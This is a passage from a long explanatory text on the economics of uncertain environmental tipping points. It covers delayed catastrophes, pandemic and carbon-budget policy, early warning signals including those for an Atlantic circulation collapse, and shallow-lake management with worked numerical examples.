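| In one step, ten years ago | 5% |

Because λ is constant, the decision depends on the past only through the current stock, the highest stock so far and the legacy.

### Three targets

Discounting makes a delayed loss count for less. If an event arrives at rate λ and the discount rate is r, the loss it causes counts for λ/(λ + r) times as much as the same loss today. With λ at 20 per cent and r at 5 per cent, this factor is 0.8.

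Suppose the manager knows that she has already crossed the threshold. Another unit of stock can't make the event any more likely, but it may make the damage larger, by D′(Q). She should therefore aim for the level at which

g(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] D′(Q).

Liski and Salanié call this level Q_D. If she knows instead that she hasn't crossed the threshold, another unit might trigger the event, so she should stop where

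g(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] h(Q)D(Q).

They call this level Q_E, where E stands for experimentation, because each new level is an experiment whose result comes later. Neither Q_D nor Q_E can be above the no-event target, Q_N.

In the earlier worked example, g(Q) = 10 − Q and the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 20. Suppose one event costs 50 whatever the stock, while another costs 5 per unit of stock when it arrives, and so also costs 50 at a stock of 10.

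| Target | Event costs 50 | Event costs 5 per unit of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Q_N (no event possible) | 10 | 10 |
| Q_D (event on its way) | 10 | 6 |
| Q_E (event not triggered) | 6.94 | 7.57 |

If the event causes a loss of 50 whatever the stock, a manager who knows it is coming gains nothing by holding back, so Q_D equals Q_N. Q_E is higher than when the event follows immediately (6.94 compared with 6.34) only because a later loss matters less.

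When Q_E is below Q_D, the manager who starts at a low stock stops for good where

g(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] × [(1 − π)h(Q)D(Q) + πD′(Q)].

This condition includes both older models as special cases. If there is no delay, the legacy is always zero and λ/(λ + r) is 1, which leaves g = hD, the rule for an unknown threshold. If π is 1, only the term with D′ remains, and the event is bound to come, as in the hazard-rate model. Economists who use a hazard rate in effect assume that the threshold has already been crossed, while those who use an unknown threshold without delay assume that it hasn't.

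But the union covers only hazard rates that don't depend on the stock, whereas in the fishery and carbon-price models precaution came mainly from the manager's power to lower the hazard. Liski and Salanié also assume that the damage never falls as the stock rises. This assumption excludes the case of an aquifer that the event ruins permanently, in which the manager sometimes went beyond the no-event target.

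### A legacy that makes the manager bolder

Suppose the event costs 50 at any stock, and a manager inherits a stock of 4, the highest so far. If her predecessor reached it long ago, the legacy is practically zero. Each further unit then has a 1 in 16 chance of triggering the event, seen from where she starts, and the discounted damage is 40, so each unit has an expected cost of 2.5. She goes on until g falls to 2.5, at a stock of 7.5. (As before, she can move quickly enough that no time is lost on the way.)

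If her predecessor reached 4 only yesterday, the legacy is 20 per cent. The next unit then matters only in the 80 per cent of cases in which nobody has crossed the threshold, so its expected cost falls to 2 and she goes on to 8. She is less careful because the damage is more likely to have been done already.

Both managers go past Q_E (6.94). By then, their earlier steps may already have triggered the event, in which case another unit does no further harm.

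Liski and Salanié prove that this holds whenever Q_E is below Q_D and the manager starts low enough. The stock never falls, and it settles between Q_E and Q_D. The final stock is higher when the legacy at the stopping point is higher. They call this attitude fatalism. If no event comes, the manager grows more certain that she is safe, but she has no reason to move because she is already above Q_E.

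### A legacy that calls for retreat

When the event costs 5 per unit of stock, Q_D is below Q_E, and the manager can reduce the damage by lowering the stock. Suppose she inherits a stock of 8 that her predecessor has only just reached. The legacy is 40 per cent, so the event has an 8 per cent chance of occurring in the coming year.

She can lower the stock by one unit for a year and then restore it. This postpones a benefit of g by a year, which costs rg in interest. There is also a chance of πλ that the event arrives first, in which case she loses g altogether but reduces the damage by D′. If she can move freely in both directions, her best stock for the moment is where

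(r + πλ)g(Q) = πλD′(Q),

unless that is above the highest level anyone has tried.

| Quiet years | Legacy | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 31% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 23% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 17% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 8% | 8.0 |

She goes back to 6.9 at once, then returns to 8 over six years and stays there. Going past 8 would require new experiments, which aren't worthwhile above Q_E. In about 28 per cent of cases the event occurs during those six years, and she loses between 35 and 40 instead of 40. If the loss were 50 at any stock, she would stay at 8 from the beginning.

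This best path reverses direction because each year without the event is now evidence that the manager's past steps were safe. Such a reversal never happened when a crossing was apparent at once. The final stock doesn't depend on the legacy. Liski and Salanié show that it is the higher of Q_E and the highest level already tried, provided that the manager neither ends up at the no-event target nor triggers the event for certain. A higher legacy only makes the retreat deeper or longer.

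### A pandemic

Liski and Salanié's main application is an epidemic in which too many infections trigger a breakdown of the health system. The government can restrict contact between people, which slows the disease but lowers output. After a breakdown it loses control of both.

In one simulation, a breakdown doubles the death rate and cuts output by 5 per cent. The government would let infections settle at 300 if no breakdown were possible (the scale is arbitrary). It would aim for 110 (Q_D) if it knew one was coming, and for 50 (Q_E) if it knew none was on its way. Q_E is below Q_D because most of the damage doesn't depend on the number of infections. At 50 infected, lost output makes up about five-sixths of that damage. Starting from 32 infected, the government lets the disease spread as fast as it can and stops somewhere between 50 and 110, at a higher number if it inherits a higher legacy.

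In a second simulation, deaths are given more weight and infections start at 230, the no-event target for the new parameters. If there is any positive legacy, the government now begins with a complete lockdown. It relaxes the lockdown as time passes without an event, and infections climb back to 230. Liski and Salanié compare this to the "hammer-and-dance" policies of the Covid-19 years, in which governments first suppressed the virus and then let life resume.

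The switch from leniency to lockdown depends heavily on how close the growth rate of infections after a breakdown, 2 per cent per period, is to the discount rate of 2.3 per cent. Growth in infections nearly offsets the discounting of later deaths. By Liski and Salanié's formulas, a breakdown multiplies the discounted deaths per infected person by 19 in this simulation, compared with 3 in the other one. If infections grew by only 1 per cent here, as they do in the other simulation, the factor would be about 4.

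They also use the legacy to interpret the Nordic countries' responses to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable. They interpret this as belief in a high legacy, and the early restrictions in Finland and Norway as belief in a low one. Both interpretations are hard to fit into the model at once. Where a high legacy makes a government lenient, the optimal policy never reduces infections that start low, so a low legacy can't explain a strict lockdown. Where lockdowns are optimal, a higher legacy makes the optimal lockdown stricter, so Sweden's should have been the strictest. The model would fit better if the countries had also disagreed about how much a lockdown could soften a breakdown.

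### A carbon budget

In the full version of Liski and Salanié's carbon-budget example, the event comes after a delay and causes a further harm of v₀ for every unit of carbon used by the time it arrives. Each unit is still worth u₁ to the planner, however much she has used, so without the threat she would keep using carbon forever.

If she knows the event is coming, she compares u₁ with the discounted harm, v₀λ/(λ + r). With λ at 20 per cent and r at 5 per cent, she should remove carbon from the air if v₀ is more than 1.25 times u₁. Otherwise she should use as much as she can.

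Suppose v₀ is small, and the planner starts below Q_E without knowing whether she has triggered the event. If her inherited legacy is below a critical level, she uses carbon at the fastest possible rate and then stops. Her total budget is larger when the legacy is higher. Above the critical level she never stops, so she is certain to trigger the event. Stopping would help only if the threshold were still ahead, which she thinks unlikely and which becomes impossible once she has passed every possible threshold. It would also mean giving up carbon she could use before the event arrives.

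This result requires Q_D to exceed the highest possible threshold. In the worked example, Q_D was never more than 10, while the threshold could be as high as 20, so no legacy could justify making the event certain. A planner might also have a reason to stop if carbon became less valuable to her as she used more of it.

If v₀ is large and the planner starts with a carbon total above Q_E, she keeps that total unchanged when the legacy is small. When the legacy is larger, she removes carbon as fast as possible, then emits again until the total returns to its starting level. A larger legacy delays both the switch from removing to emitting and the return to the starting level.

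The length of the delay matters a great deal for ice sheets. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) reports that, for millennia, the world could be committed to more melting than has yet happened. With an average delay of 1,000 years and a discount rate of 3 per cent, λ/(λ + r) is about 0.03. A planner who knew that the ice was lost would then start removing carbon only if the harm per unit were at least 31 times the value of using it. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 11 times. For such slow events, the advice therefore depends at least as much on how the planner values the distant future as on the legacy.

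### Other kinds of delay

A constant λ means that a triggered event that has not yet arrived is as likely to arrive in its tenth year as in its first. That probably makes the manager optimistic too early, since many slow processes take some minimum time. In the example where she went from 0 to 6 in one step, suppose the delay were exactly five years. If no event occurred, the legacy would stay at 30 per cent for five years and then drop to zero, whereas with a constant λ it would fall gradually to 14 per cent over the same period.

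She also has to know λ. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 2 per cent a year, ten years without a sign of a crossing lower the legacy only to 17 per cent, instead of 5, because the absence of signs may just mean that the delay is long.

The manager in Liski and Salanié's model gets no warning between the crossing and the event, either. But an ice sheet loses its ice gradually, so she could get evidence of a crossing from measurements well before the worst of the damage. Her beliefs would then depend on those measurements as well as on how much time had passed.

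She also cannot lengthen the delay. If a lower stock delayed the event, she would have a reason to retreat even when the damage was the same at any stock. In the worked example with a constant damage of 50, Q_D would be about 9.1 instead of 10 if the hazard rate after a crossing were 2 per cent a year per unit of stock. The effect is small because the event would come within a few years anyway.

In some physical systems, a quick retreat can cancel a crossing. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) studies a model of the monsoon, which shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The monsoon can survive a temporary excess, but an excess that lasts twice as long can be only about a quarter as large. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) studies the mathematical form that many such tipping points share,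 and finds that the safe limit for short overshoots is substantially lower than this rule suggests. If a crossing can be cancelled, a high legacy is a reason to act quickly rather than a reason for fatalism, and Liski and Salanié's model omits that reason.

### Stress that keeps building

The delay can also come before the crossing. *Inertia in risk; improving economic models of catastrophes* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2017) models a danger that lags behind the stock. In its climate example, as described in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), warming builds up environmental stress that can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised.

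Suppose that stress closes a tenth of its gap to the stock each year, and that the event happens when stress reaches an unknown level between 0 and 20. A manager raises the stock from 0 to 8 and holds it there. After five years without the event, stress has reached 3.3. She knows that she hasn't triggered the event, but if she keeps the stock at 8, there is still a 28 per cent chance that she will. She can remove that risk by lowering the stock to 3.3. The manager in Liski and Salanié's model can't remove her risk this way, because it comes from a crossing that has already happened.

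Crépin and Nævdal point out that the chance that the event ever happens can therefore lie anywhere between zero and one. In the standard hazard-rate model, an event with a lasting hazard is certain to happen eventually. They also find that inertia qualitatively changes how the best policy responds to the damage and the discount rate. In a real case, a retreat makes the manager safe only if the delay lies between the stock and the trigger, not between the trigger and the harm.

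### A century without an event

Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, model how a long quiet period changes a planner's beliefs, using a calibration based on earlier work on climate tipping points. The planner starts out 80 per cent sure that warming will eventually cause a large, lasting loss of output. If she is right, the loss has an 8 per cent chance of arriving each decade. After a hundred years without such a loss, she is still about 64 per cent sure.

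The best carbon price depends on this belief and on income, because a richer world has more to lose. Between 2020 and 2100 the belief falls from 79 to 65 per cent, but income almost quadruples, so the price rises from 14 to 46 euros a tonne of CO₂. The price starts to fall only after nearly 200 years without an event. It would stay at its initial level until 2050 only if the planner learned about four times as fast as the calibration implies.

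Gerlagh and Liski leave out the effect of new experiments to keep their model tractable. Their planner's belief only falls while nothing happens, even though the world keeps reaching new temperatures. They name Liski and Salanié's project as the place to address the omitted effect.

A rough calculation suggests that the omission matters. Gerlagh and Liski cite a model in which warming at its current pace has about a 5 per cent chance per decade of crossing a threshold. If their planner's belief is treated as a legacy, it stops falling at about 62 per cent, the point at which 8 per cent of it equals that 5 per cent. In their own calculation it reaches 45 per cent by 2200. If the world kept warming at its current pace, the planner would still think after two centuries without a catastrophe that one was more likely than not already on its way.

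## Learning where the threshold is without crossing it

So far, the manager has learned about the threshold only from the results of her own steps, either immediately, by truncation, or slowly, when a crossing took years to show. She can also get information before the event. Scientists can study the system, or she can experiment on it herself. If she can undo a crossing, she can find the threshold by trial and error. Some systems also begin to behave differently as they approach a threshold. Whether she should slow down in the hope of getting such information or take more risk to get it depends on its source.

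### Buying a test

In the earlier worked example, the next unit of stock brought in 10 − Q, crossing the threshold cost 50, and the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. The manager stopped at 6.34. Now suppose a survey costs 2 and shows whether the threshold lies between her current stock and the no-event target of 10, but not where.

If she buys the survey at 6.34, it has a 27 per cent chance of finding a threshold ahead, in which case she stays where she is. Otherwise she goes on to 10 without risk and gains 6.7. The survey is therefore worth 73 per cent of 6.7, or 4.9.

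If she knows from the start that she can buy it, she should do so much earlier.

| Stock at which she buys the survey | Final stock if no event happens | Chance of the event | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.34 | 32% | 21.7 |
| 6.34 | 6.34 or 10 | 32% | 23.6 |
| 3.07 | 3.07 or 10 | 15% | 26.8 |
| 0 | 2.93 or 10 | 15% | 26.5 |

If the manager plans to survey for the threshold, a step from 5 to 6 is no longer worth its risk. If there is no threshold below 10, she can gain that unit safely after the survey, so taking it beforehand helps only if the threshold lies between 6 and 10. The best stock at which to buy a survey that costs c is 10 − √(50 − c). She would pay up to 8.1 for the survey, because it also lets her avoid some of the risky steps she would otherwise take before reaching 6.34.

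The prospect of outside research is therefore a reason to wait, even though she may go further after seeing the result than she otherwise would have. At 3.07, there is a 59 per cent chance that the result will lead her to go to 10. But if the result took five years, the delay would lose her about half of what she gains from the survey at a 5 per cent discount rate.

A worse event makes the survey more valuable. If crossing the threshold caused a loss of 200, she would stay at zero without a survey. A survey would give her an even chance of a safe gain of 50, so she would pay up to 25 for it.

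### Experimenting on the system

Adaptive management means running a system partly as an experiment. The manager changes the pressure on it slightly, watches the response and revises her beliefs before the next change. Rogers found that managers should take extra risk in order to learn, whatever starting beliefs or type of ecosystem he assumed, but the risk is extra only compared with what a manager who ignores the value of information would take. Tsur and Zemel's manager already takes that value into account, because a new level that proves safe remains available to her for ever, so she has no reason to experiment beyond her usual stopping point.

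A small experiment is most useful if it reveals something about levels the manager hasn't reached. If nothing changes until the threshold, a small step shows only that the step itself was safe. Even when the response changes gradually, the warning may come late. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, simulated a lake that phosphorus tips into a permanently murky state. They compared four statistical methods for updating beliefs about the lake, all of which initially overestimated how much pollution it could take. The methods learned fastest near the transition, when there was least time left to act. One approached the true probability of tipping only after the measurements showed a strong signal. The test was also an easy one, because measurement error was the only source of randomness.

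One way to look for a threshold is to risk only a small part of the system. *Scientific Adaptive Management*, a set of course notes, suggests treating the bays of a lake as separate experiments. That could work if the bays are similar and their waters mix little, but an ocean current can't be divided into separate experiments.

### Crossings that she can undo

Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study a pollutant that doesn't accumulate. It causes damage when its flow, q, exceeds a fixed but unknown threshold, and the manager can repair the damage at a cost. A harmless trial raises the lowest value the threshold could have, as truncation did, while a harmful one lowers the highest, so the manager can close in on the threshold from both sides.

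Suppose each unit of emissions earns a manager 1 a year and the threshold lies between 8 and 12. A trial at 10 has an even chance of being safe. If it is safe, she can emit 2 more units every year, which is worth 40 at a 5 per cent discount rate. If it isn't, she pays for the repair and goes back to 8. The trial is worthwhile as long as a repair costs less than 40, or less than 20 at a 10 per cent discount rate, even if she never tries again.

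She can also take smaller steps. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a small increase is worth 20 per unit, and the chance of crossing the threshold is 1 divided by the width of the remaining range for each unit. If repairs cost 40, she keeps experimenting until the range is 2 units wide, when the expected repair cost per unit equals the gain.

Groeneveld and colleagues measure experimentation by how much the chance to learn changes the best level of emissions. As in the example, their model gives less experimentation at higher discount rates. Higher repair costs can increase or decrease experimentation, presumably because a manager with very cheap repairs would cross the threshold without needing to learn anything, and one with very expensive repairs wouldn't risk crossing it. The best sequence of trials can cross the same threshold several times, unless the event is irreversible, in which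 case the first crossing ends the experiment. If the threshold were at 8.3 and repairs were cheap, for example, the manager might cross it at 10, again at 9 and again at 8.5.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which scientists call critical slowing down. Suppose that a fraction a of any disturbance remains after a year, and that random shocks with variance s² arrive every year. The variance of the system's state then settles at s²/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3s² to 5.3s². The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one year's deviation and the next, equals a. An observer can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without touching the system.

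If both rise, a threshold is more likely to be near. But Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that the signal is the same for a major collapse and a minor rearrangement, so the manager needs a model of the system to tell which to expect. The possibility of a signal is a reason to approach slowly and keep measuring, because the signal is hard to detect far from the threshold.

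Early studies found warning signals before regime shifts. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating predators in a Wisconsin lake until the lake changed regime. Variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand. In another lake, Wang and colleagues found sediments showing that the water had flickered between clear and murky for years before the final change. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports flickering more than a thousand years before two wet periods ended in Africa. In all these cases, however, the researchers knew that a transition had happened, and a fair test must also include systems that didn't tip.

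In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested early warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that led up to a critical transition (a jump between alternative stable states) and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers used the data processing that suited each method best. A machine-learning model flagged 92 per cent of the transitions in monthly data but also raised a false alarm for 80 per cent of the other series, so an alarm increased the odds of a transition by only 15 per cent. Another version raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 12 per cent of the transitions.

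The best all-round indicator detected 70 per cent of the transitions in yearly data and correctly gave no warning for 52 per cent of the series without a transition. In the worked example, a survey with those error rates would be worth only 0.3 to the manager at 6.34, compared with 4.9 for a perfect survey.

### How often field data show a threshold

There may also be fewer thresholds to find than the theory suggests. O'Brien and colleagues identified critical transitions in only four of the nine lakes they studied, and in each of those four, either the plant plankton or the animal plankton went through one, but not both. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive meta-analysis of field data that could rarely detect threshold responses.

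Regulators seem to work with thresholds far more often than researchers report them. *BBEST practices* collected about 27,000 observations of how river flow affects ecosystems in and around Texas. Thresholds made up 83 per cent of the observations in reports by expert panels and a state programme, but about 2 per cent of those in the scientific literature.

A threshold that researchers can't detect may still exist. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that warning methods need long, continuous records, which are often unavailable. If nobody has pushed a system past its threshold, the data contain no trace of that threshold. The field evidence should make a manager less sure that her ecosystem has a threshold, but it does little to help her locate one.

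### Dating a collapse in the Atlantic

The most prominent attempt to use warning signals concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south and helps keep Western Europe mild. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the circulation would collapse in 2057, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

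Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, instead used salinity near the Atlantic's southern boundary and estimated a collapse date of 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 2037 to 2064. They warned that the agreement between the two dates might be a coincidence. The published version, *Optimal Observation Locations for Early Warning* (2025), still recommends measuring salinity there, but its abstract no longer gives a collapse date for the real ocean.

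These ranges are much too narrow. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the Ditlevsens' method to other temperature records and indicators of the circulation. The estimated tipping dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond 4700, and some were infinite. When they applied the method to simulated data from a system that cannot tip, it always produced a finite date. The published error bars account for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

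Simulated collapses, where the true date is known, give similar results. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation before a collapse in a climate model, and most 150-year stretches of data gave the wrong date. In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), the standard indicators couldn't identify 200 years ahead which runs would tip. An estimate can also be dangerously late. In a simple model from *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), where the whole circulation fails at once, one of the tracked quantities puts the collapse much too late and another gives no warning.

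Evidence that the Atlantic circulation is losing stability is stronger than the evidence for any particular tipping date. Ben-Yami and colleagues accept that the signs of slower recovery remain significant after accounting for errors in the data. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds such signs in both observations and models, and concludes that the real circulation could tip much earlier than in the models. However, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 61 experts broadly agreed that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether realistic emissions could tip the circulation at all.

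The threshold may not be a fixed level of warming. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in a climate model. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the Atlantic overturning circulation survived 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the current rate, it began to collapse at about 2°C. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the usual early warning indicators tended to give false alarms when the danger came from the speed of change.

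Physical measurements may do better. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, studied the boundary between ocean states that recover and states that collapse. In their model, changes in heat and fresh water made North Atlantic surface water denser overall when the ocean recovered and lighter when it collapsed. They propose using this lightening as a sign that a collapse has begun, but by then it may be too late to prevent it.

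### Early enough to stop

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write that a useful warning depends on how fast the system is approaching the threshold and how many years of data it takes to detect a change. They consider the conditions for such a warning only "marginally fulfilled" for the Atlantic. Lohmann shows that, at realistic speeds, slower recovery may become detectable only long after the system has passed the point of no return. A signal that late could help only if a quick retreat can undo the crossing.

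In a simulation described in Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream*, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north 25 years before the Atlantic circulation began to collapse. Ben-Yami said this warning time could shrink to "almost nothing" under faster, more realistic change.

In the worked example, suppose that a reliable signal appears 1 unit before the threshold. The manager needs four months to tell it from noise, then a year to bring the flow steadily down to zero. If she has been adding one unit a year, the stock rises by another 0.83 after the signal appears, and she stops just short of the threshold. If she has been adding two units a year, it rises by 1.67 and she crosses. Slowing down delays her benefits, but at a 5 per cent discount rate the value of raising the stock safely from 0 to 10 falls only slightly, from about 46 to 43.

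If we ignore the loss from that delay, a manager who can always stop within 1 unit of the threshold can head for 10 and stop if the signal appears. Her expected gain is then 39.2, compared with 21.7 if she stops at 6.34. If she can't stop in time, the signal doesn't help her, and 6.34 is still the best place to stop. If she trusts the signal anyway and heads for 10, her expected gain falls to 16.7.

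## Shallow lakes: two stable states and policies that depend on the starting point

So far the threshold has been a fixed level that the manager either knows or looks for. Brozović and Schlenker's lake, for example, starts to recycle a set amount of phosphorus when the stock passes a fixed level. In a more realistic lake model, the threshold comes from processes that reinforce each other, and its position depends on how much phosphorus people let in. Even if the manager understands these processes, the best policy may depend on the lake's state when she takes over.

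### How a lake turns murky

*Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2013) describes the biology of lakes up to about 3 metres deep. Rain washes fertiliser off fields into the lake, where its phosphorus feeds algae. The algae cloud the water, and the plants on the lake bed die for lack of light. Tiny animals that eat algae lose their hiding places among the plants, so fish catch more of them and the algae multiply. Without roots to hold it down, the sediment also stirs up more easily. A modest cut in fertiliser may then not bring the plants back, because the water is still too dark for them.

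Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock put this feedback into an equation in 1999. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use it in the form

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the phosphorus in the algae, which is the stock Q of this model. The loading, a, is the phosphorus people add, and bx is what the lake loses as phosphorus sinks or flows out. The last term is the phosphorus the lake recycles, which is tiny in a clean lake, rises steeply as the lake gets murkier, and levels off at 1.

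Suppose that b is 0.6 and people add 0.1 per unit of time.

| Phosphorus, x | Loading plus recycling | Loss | Change per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.120 | +0.018 |
| 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.240 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.420 | +0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.690 | 0.720 | −0.030 |

A lake that starts below 0.5 settles at 0.333, and one that starts above 0.5 settles at 1. The threshold is therefore 0.5, but only for this loading.

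### Tipping points and the way back

At a steady state, the loading equals bx − x²/(1 + x²). As x increases from zero, this expression climbs to a peak, falls to a trough, then climbs again. The peak and trough occur where b = 2x/(1 + x²)², which for b = 0.6 gives x = 0.41 and x = 0.79.

The peak corresponds to a loading of 0.102. As the loading rises to that level, the clean steady state and the threshold move closer until they meet. With any more loading, the lake has only a murky steady state, with phosphorus at about 1.02. Cutting the loading back to 0.1 then leaves the lake murky. It clears only when the loading falls below the trough, at about 0.090, and phosphorus then drops from 0.79 to 0.24. This is hysteresis in its narrower sense, since the loading has to fall 12 per cent below the level that turned the lake murky.

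The change can be slow. With a loading of 0.103, about 1 per cent too high, phosphorus takes more than 100 time units to rise from 0.31 to 0.51, and a manager who notices the rise can still reverse it cheaply. In *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, Gromov and Upmann (2021) point out that thresholds affect how fast a lake changes, so the phosphorus level itself never jumps. They see this as one reason thresholds are hard to find in data.

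Whether a lake can recover depends on b. Recycling never rises by more than 3√3/8, or about 0.65, per unit of phosphorus. If b is higher than that, losses always grow faster than recycling, and the lake responds smoothly to any loading. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake has two tipping points and can recover. If b is 0.5 or less, recycling alone can keep the lake murky. At b = 0.49, for example, a lake whose phosphorus has passed 0.82 settles at 1.22 even if people add no more. Only a change in b can then restore it, and Mäler and colleagues suggest that releasing certain kinds of fish might do this.

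### What the manager wants

In Mäler and colleagues' model, society's welfare at each moment is ln a − cx². The first term is the benefit to farmers of releasing phosphorus. The second is the harm to anglers, bathers and water companies, and c is the weight the manager gives that harm.

If she doesn't discount the future, she only has to find the best steady state. With b = 0.6 and c = 1, that state has a loading of about 0.1 and a phosphorus level of about 0.33, and it is the clean steady state in the table above. This loading is only 2 per cent below the tipping point. Wagener finds such narrow margins fairly typical, and warns that a small error in the model or a random shock could push the lake past the tipping point. If c is 0.36 or less, the best steady state is a murky one, because the lake is worth more to society as a drain for phosphorus than as a clean lake.

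A manager who discounts at a rate r compares the gain from one more unit of loading, 1/a, with the harm that unit does later. Each unit of phosphorus in the lake does harm of 2cx per unit of time. It drains away at rate b, but it also adds to recycling, so the net rate at which its effect fades is

k(x) = b − 2x/(1 + x²)².

If μ is the present value of all the later harm from an extra unit, her best plan satisfies

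1/a = μ and dμ/dt = (r + k)μ − 2cx.

At a steady state μ is constant, so

1/a = 2cx/(r + k(x)), where a = bx − x²/(1 + x²).

The next table applies this condition with b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and r = 0.03.

| Phosphorus, x | Loading that keeps it there | Gain from one more unit | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.097 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.39 | 0.102 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 10.0 | unlimited |
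| 0.80 | 0.090 | 11.1 | 22.8 |
| 0.91 | 0.093 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1.20 | 0.130 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.58 | 0.235 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2.00 | 0.400 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

At a phosphorus level of 0.5, an extra unit increases recycling so much that its effect grows faster than discounting reduces it. The gain and the harm from an extra unit are equal at 0.39, 0.91 and 1.58, the three steady states that Mäler and colleagues report. They derive these for two communities that don't cooperate and have c = 1, which together behave like one manager with c = 0.5. The manager wouldn't settle at 0.91, because slightly above it another unit is worth adding, and slightly below it one is worth removing. The remaining candidates are 0.39, where the lake is clean, and 1.58, where it is murky.

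If c were 1, all the figures for later harm would double. The gain would then equal the harm only at 0.35, so she would aim for a clean lake from any starting point.

### The Skiba point

With c = 0.5, the manager has to compare restricting the loading until the lake is clean with letting it go murky and using it as a drain. The table gives the present value of each plan, found by solving the conditions above numerically. The values are negative because the loading is below 1, and only the differences matter. A difference of 1 is worth about as much as a permanent 3 per cent increase in the loading that did the lake no harm.

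| Phosphorus at the start | Value of the clean plan | Value of the murky plan | First loading, clean plan | First loading, murky plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −83.0 | −85.6 | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | −84.9 | −86.3 | 0.052 | 0.161 |
| 0.9 | −86.8 | −86.8 | 0.053 | 0.180 |
| 1.0 | −88.5 | −87.4 | 0.061 | 0.195 |
| 1.1 | −90.0 | −87.9 | 0.076 | 0.207 |

The clean plan is better when the starting phosphorus level is below about 0.9, and the murky plan is better above that. The two are equally good at the Skiba point, named after A. K. Skiba, who found such a point in 1978 in an economic growth model where capital became more productive as it accumulated, up to a certain amount. Mäler and colleagues prove that the lake has only one Skiba point. An extra unit of phosphorus at the start lowers the value of either plan by 1/a. The clean plan has the smaller loading a, so its value falls faster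 as the starting level rises, and the two values can be equal only once.

The clean plan is the worse choice at high phosphorus levels because recovery takes so long. From a start of 1.0, phosphorus takes about 18 units of time to fall to 0.45. For most of that time, farmers can release only about half as much as they could with a clean lake, and discounting reduces the benefits of a clean lake by about 40 per cent because they come so late.

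Two managers with the same goals, knowledge and kind of lake can therefore be right to choose opposite policies if their lakes start at different points. A manager whose lake starts at 0.8 should cut the loading to 0.052 and restore the lake, while one whose lake starts at 1.0 should allow a loading of 0.195, nearly four times as much.

A delay can also change which policy is right. Suppose a lake is at 0.85 and a council keeps the loading at 0.15 while it debates a clean-up. Cleaning up is the better plan when the debate begins, but within one unit of time the lake passes the Skiba point and the murky plan becomes better. Near that point, the wrong plan is only slightly worse than the right one. At 0.85 the murky plan is worse by about 0.7, equivalent to losing 2 per cent of the loading for ever. Letting a clean lake go murky is a much bigger mistake, since the clean steady state is worth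 −78.7 and the murky one −90.0. Even so, a manager whose lake is already in the murky steady state should leave it there.

The starting stock also mattered when the manager didn't know where the threshold was, but in that case she kept the stock at its starting level anywhere in the equilibrium interval. Near a Skiba point, she instead moves it away quickly in one direction or the other.

### When the starting point stops mattering

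A manager who didn't discount the future would restore this lake from any starting point, because with c = 0.5 the clean steady state is better and a temporary sacrifice is negligible over an infinite horizon. Wagener's map of the undiscounted problem shows that the starting state matters only if b is 0.5 or less, when a murky lake can't recover. In lakes that can recover, the Skiba point exists only because the manager discounts the future.

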